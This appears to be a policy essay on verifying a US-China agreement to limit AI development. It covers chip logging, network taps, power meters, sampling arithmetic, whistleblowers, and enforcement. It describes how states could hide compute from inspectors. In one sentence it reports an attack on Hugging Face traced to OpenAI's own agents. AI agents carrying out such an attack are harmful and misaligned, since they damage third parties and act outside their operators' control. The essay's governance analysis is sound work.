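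A limit on capability growth would most directly address what people fear about an intelligence explosion, but inspectors can test only the models they know about. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's benchmarks gave conflicting results in August on whether progress had sped up, even though neither organisation was trying to hide a violation.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limiting the scale of training, tracking chips, and restricting dangerous research. The paper lists the drawbacks: the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The limits on training would be far easier to verify than the limits on research, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard.

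### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions: whether a state did the computing it declared, whether that computing followed the rules, whether the state used its known data centres for anything else, and whether it has hidden ones. The paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. It is a working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been formally peer reviewed. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

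The most direct evidence would come from the AI chips. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved software, and that software could log everything the chip runs and sign the log with a key the chip's owner can't read. Inspectors could then learn which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let them test the model without seeing its weights. Both features fail if the owner can tamper with the chip, and such features have a poor security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Under a US-China agreement, each side might also have to trust chips from the other's suppliers. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential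 testing with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand attacks by a determined state.

Network taps avoid some of these problems by putting the monitoring in a separate device. A tap would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, so inspectors could look for traffic that doesn't fit the declared work. Both governments could examine the design in advance, and technicians could add the taps to existing data centres. But a tap that captured all the traffic would have to sit so close to the chips that manufacturers would need to redesign the hardware connecting them. Taps placed further away capture less, and no tap helps much if the owner encrypts the data and withholds the key. In 2025 engineers still had to find or design suitable taps.

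Power meters and other analog sensors measure how hard the chips are working. If a data centre declares work that needs 70 megawatts but its chips draw 100, the other 30 are unaccounted for. Inspectors would also test the declarations by having computers guarded by both sides re-run random pieces of the declared work and check whether the results match. The sensors' weakness is measurement error, because a 5% margin would let a site with 100,000 chips hide the work of 5,000. The sensors might be simple, but researchers have not yet found a reliable way to estimate computing from their readings, and precise coverage might require one sensor per chip.

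The other three layers depend mostly on people. Whistleblower programmes would give employees regular meetings with inspectors, anonymous channels and possibly rewards for reporting a violation. These programmes need little new technology and could start soon. Large AI projects have involved too many people to keep secrets easily. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. A government could still assign a secret project to a small, loyal team and keep it under surveillance. Automation would make that easier, for the same reason that it would make a coup easier to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. A government that wanted to cheat would then need someone to remove that training, and that person might reveal the violation.

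Inspectors could also interview employees and look for contradictions between their accounts, as arms inspectors already do. Nobody knows how often this would catch people who had rehearsed their answers. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

Finally, intelligence services can already recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the other state's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. But intelligence is hard for other countries to check, and a state that finds no violations can't tell whether its rival is complying or hiding them well.

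One layer can expose an attempt to defeat another. A government that secretly altered a chip design would involve factory staff, any of whom might talk. Satellites and supply records add weaker evidence of the same kind. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but it might have to hire one of the few companies that know how. The layers are less independent if the same trick defeats several of them. Fifty carefully chosen people working with AI agents, for example, might produce no whistleblower, no contradictions in interviews and no informant for a foreign spy.

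In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) tested several possible agreements against deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. They still found workable ways to verify some of them, for example with computations that preserve privacy. They were least hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields such as weapons, where they expect severe political obstacles. They also argue that investing now would widen the choice of agreements later by making verification cheaper and less of a security risk. Both teams think verification is possible in principle, but neither claims that a government could deploy a complete system today.

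### What 300 samples can show

Re-running declared work relies on the same arithmetic as sampling entries from a company's log. Inspectors would divide the declared computing into segments of equal size. If a state has misdescribed 1% of them and inspectors re-run 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

or about 95%. The chance falls quickly as the violation gets smaller. The table applies the sum to a state that declares the work of a million chips.

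| Share of segments misdescribed | Equivalent in chips | Chance of picking one in 300 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | 29,956 |

Inspectors would probably not need the last row, because 100 chips are far below the scale that Baker and colleagues want to police. But the number of samples has to depend on the size of violation that would matter. A 1% violation involves 100,000 chips in a country that has ten million, ten times as many as in a country that has one million.

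Inspectors who pick a false segment also might not recognise it, because AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice and inspectors would have to accept close matches. If they recognised 80% of false segments, the 95% in the first row would fall to 91%. Some honest segments would also fail to match. If 1% did, a state that had followed every rule would still have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 samples. Inspectors should therefore respond to a single mismatch by running more tests before they accuse a state of cheating.

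A more basic limit of sampling is that inspectors can re-run only work that a state has declared. To detect undeclared work on the same chips, they would need power meters or network taps. Re-running declared work cannot reveal a secret data centre, however many segments inspectors check.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre. Their chance of catching a cheat is then about 20%, and spending more on samples would not raise it.

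### Hidden compute and better algorithms

The hardest objection to verification is that a software-driven intelligence explosion would leave few visible signs. A state could improve its algorithms on hardware it already had, without building a new data centre or buying more chips, and each improvement would reduce the number of chips it needed to hide.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips for three months today, and better algorithms cut the number of chips needed by two-thirds every year. After four years, about 1,200 chips would be enough, which is roughly the lower limit of what Baker and colleagues count as large-scale computing. If research moved ten times faster, those four years of progress would take less than five months. An agreement could stop constraining the most dangerous models while states were still negotiating the number of inspectors.

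Baker and colleagues largely accept this. They think states probably cannot use verification to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach forever, since chips also become better and more plentiful. They see its purpose as watching the most advanced systems long enough for governments to prepare defences. States could gain more time by limiting chip production and perhaps the largest experiments with new algorithms.

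Defenders of verification reply that large-scale research still needs a lot of compute, because automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips. A secret project with 1% of a leading developer's hardware could run only about 1% as many researchers of the same kind. But by Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI, even 1% would do the equivalent of about 200,000 researcher-days of work every day, many times what any company's human staff can do. The defenders' argument therefore depends mainly on whether useful experiments need huge clusters. If they do, the secret project would have too few chips to make use of most of that research capacity.

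The reply also works better against a state that wants to overtake its rivals than against one that wants a model capable of designing a weapon. To overtake its rivals, a state has to beat projects that may have a hundred times its compute and access to the same published ideas. To build the weapon-designing model, it only has to reach a fixed level of ability, even if its rivals are far ahead, and reaching that level costs less every year.

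Companies could test how much AI research depends on compute. They could give matched teams of researchers the same amount of time but different computing budgets, say 100%, 10% and 1% of a normal allowance, and then try each team's best ideas in full-size training runs. If the ideas from the smallest budget worked nearly as well, a small hidden project would be a serious threat, and inspectors would need to track much smaller groups of chips. If most of those ideas failed at full size, inspectors could concentrate on large sites. Companies could also search their records for how many past breakthroughs came from experiments that used little compute. They would need to give officials only the results, so they could keep their methods private.

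Governments could also test how well computing can be hidden. One country could secretly set up a modest cluster on its own territory and ask an ally's inspectors to find it. A few such exercises would give better evidence about the 20% figure in the earlier example than theory could.

### The scheme in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes in detail how a US-China agreement might work. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

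*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, explains the main mechanism, in which each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others in the agreement were doing. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. If the equipment works, that is a small expense, at $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion site.

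A second summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), puts the share of chips tracked at 98.5%. It says the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and that the plan assumes untrackable computing won't become a practical alternative for about ten years.

The remaining 1.5% could still be many chips. If the world had 40 million advanced chips (an invented figure), 600,000 would be outside the system. They would probably belong to many owners in many countries, so no one could easily assemble them all. Kokotajlo also argues that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This repeats the earlier reply and has the same weakness, because it addresses the race for the lead better than it addresses a danger that doesn't depend on who is ahead.

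Faster research could also shorten the ten-year window. If algorithms improved ten times faster than expected, ten years of progress would take one year, about as long as it would take to build the verification system on the optimistic estimate. Plan A therefore requires governments to act before an explosion is under way.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the claim that the scheme would be "trustless", meaning that neither side would have to trust the other. Each would still have to trust the first declaration of how many chips exist, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes, and trust its rival not to use inspections for spying. Friedman adds that monitoring can detect a broken promise but can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology and relative power change. He is right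 about "trustless", but to be useful an agreement only needs to replace trust in a rival's intentions with trust in things that both sides can examine. His point about motives is harder to answer because better monitoring would not resolve it.

### Missiles in the Soviet Union, centrifuges and magnets in Iraq

Inspection worked well under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side watched the other destroy missiles and visited its bases, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. American inspectors at the Soviet factory in Votkinsk checked that vehicles leaving the plant weren't carrying a banned missile that resembled a permitted one. The inspections continued until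 2001.

Nuclear inspections failed in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on several ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The world learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers.

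The inspectors in Iraq could have sampled every gram of declared uranium and still missed the bomb programme, just as re-running declared AI work would miss a secret data centre. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access in countries that accept it. The agency also examines the design of nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

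Verifying an AI agreement would be more like the Iraqi case than the missile case. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of large objects, so a single missile in the wrong place proved a violation. Data centres have many legitimate uses, and an inspector standing outside one can't tell whether it is being used to research diseases or to design the next AI model. A model, unlike a missile, can also be copied onto a hard drive. Chip production would be easier to monitor, because only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could watch the gates, as they did at Votkinsk. That would cover new chips, but states would still have to find the millions that companies had already bought.

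### Research funding and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Chan and colleagues want governments to fund verification research and prepare the tools before anyone needs them. Baker and colleagues name government AI institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as possible funders. There appears to be no published total for what these funders now spend on verification. Kokotajlo's cost estimate for the first monitoring hardware alone is at least a hundred times CAISSI's regular annual budget.

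Verification needs funding for engineers to build taps and sensors that both sides can trust, and for researchers to learn how to detect a faked re-run. It also needs funding for skilled attackers, who would then try to defeat the whole system.

"Pacing the Frontier", a July letter from employees of frontier companies, asked for the capacity to pace automated AI development. Verification research would make that request concrete without committing anyone to slowing down. It would also address the most common argument against pacing, that China would not slow down too. At present, an American president who wanted a joint limit could not tell Congress how anyone would check that both countries were complying.

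### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but they have published no limit on AI development and no method of checking one. Roytburg (2026) reported on 24 September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. The next day the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

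Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the US-China dialogue would cover shared testing methods and a direct way for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

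In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. The United States still relies on state laws to require company reports. Even with both in place, Washington could not have sent a warning during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not yet traced the attack to its own agents.

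Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and two claims came out of the meeting:

- Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.
- Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's account of the meeting mentions AI safety risks and human control but no specific military limits.

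TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely difficult, because a commander who studies a target for an hour can leave the same record as one who presses "approve" without looking. The weapons are also close to the category that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to regulate in detail. The understanding may still be useful as a shared norm, but it is a poor model for an agreement about automated research, where each side would want proof that the other was complying.

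Competition over chips makes verification harder. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, as it tries to develop its own. As China makes more chips at home, American sellers' records become less useful for counting how many it has, and an agreement would depend more on inspectors inside Chinese factories. But verification could ease the dispute over chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers used its chips, it might replace some blanket bans with conditions on use. That would give China a reason to accept monitors.

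Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks the talks can help each government understand the risks. An incident channel would also give officials practice in exchanging sensitive facts, which they would need for a more ambitious agreement.

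### After a violation

Detecting a violation doesn't stop it. The IAEA refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action against themselves, so they would have to enforce an AI agreement on each other.

Baker and colleagues describe how a state could respond to ambiguous evidence of a violation. It could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand closer monitoring there, and then ask for a temporary pause of the suspect computers. If the evidence became clear, the state could impose sanctions, cut off chip exports, or stop complying itself. The most extreme options are cyberattacks and military strikes. The state would also need to know whether the violator was the other government or a disobedient company. To help tell which, an agreement could require each government to report violations on its own territory, so that a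 failure to report would be evidence of complicity.

These steps take time. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019, after five years of dispute over one type of missile. If AI research moved ten times faster than it does today, the accused state would make as much progress during a six-month dispute as it would in five years at today's pace. An AI agreement would therefore need deadlines, and pausing the suspect computers during the inquiry would help. A compliant state might accept a pause of a few days if its rival had to accept the same after a similar alarm.

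Plan A goes further by making the gains from cheating reversible. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and China would destroy the computing power they had built since signing it. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. The two countries might also build these centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

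A kill switch meant to punish cheating could also serve as a weapon. A state that planned to break the agreement could switch off its rival's computers first, and a false alarm could do the same damage. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action, which makes abuse less likely but slows the response. Third-country sites would also be politically difficult, since both governments would have to place some of their most valuable assets within easy reach of an adversary. Trump said in November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

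The threat of punishment also deters less as the potential gain from cheating grows. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one during an intelligence explosion, and that fear of this could lead its rivals to strike first. Sanctions would do little to deter a government that expects to be unbeatable in six months. Inspectors would need to detect a secret project well before it succeeded, while penalties could still hurt the violator.
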